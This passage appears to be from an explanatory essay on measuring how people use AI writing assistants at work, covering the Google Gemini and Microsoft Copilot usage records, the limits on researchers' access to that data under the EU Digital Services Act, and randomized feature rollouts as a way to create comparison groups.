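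The records include an "inactive" category for actions that Google doesn't count as engaging with Gemini. Google leaves these out of its active-use figures, so an employer looking for unnoticed AI use should probably start there. But the listed details identify only the action, program, category and feature. They don't include the AI's words or how many the user kept, so an administrator can't use them to calculate the share retained.

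Microsoft's usage report shows when each person last used Copilot in each program, though it hides names by default. Microsoft also keeps a more detailed audit log for security and legal purposes, but warns that totals from the log may not match those in its usage reports. A count of an office's Copilot users could therefore depend on the source.

Outside researchers have no general right to this data. They can persuade an employer to share its records, or recruit volunteers and install their own software, as Allcott and colleagues did with a browser extension. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but not from email or office software. Caution about access is reasonable, because calculating the retained share means comparing people's private messages with the AI's suggestions.

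Measuring influence and dependence requires a comparison group as well as records, and vendors could create one without showing anyone's email to a researcher. They already release features to some customers before others. If they chose the order at random, they could publish average results for customers with and without the feature. They would have to do this during the rollout, because few people who had never had the feature would remain afterwards.
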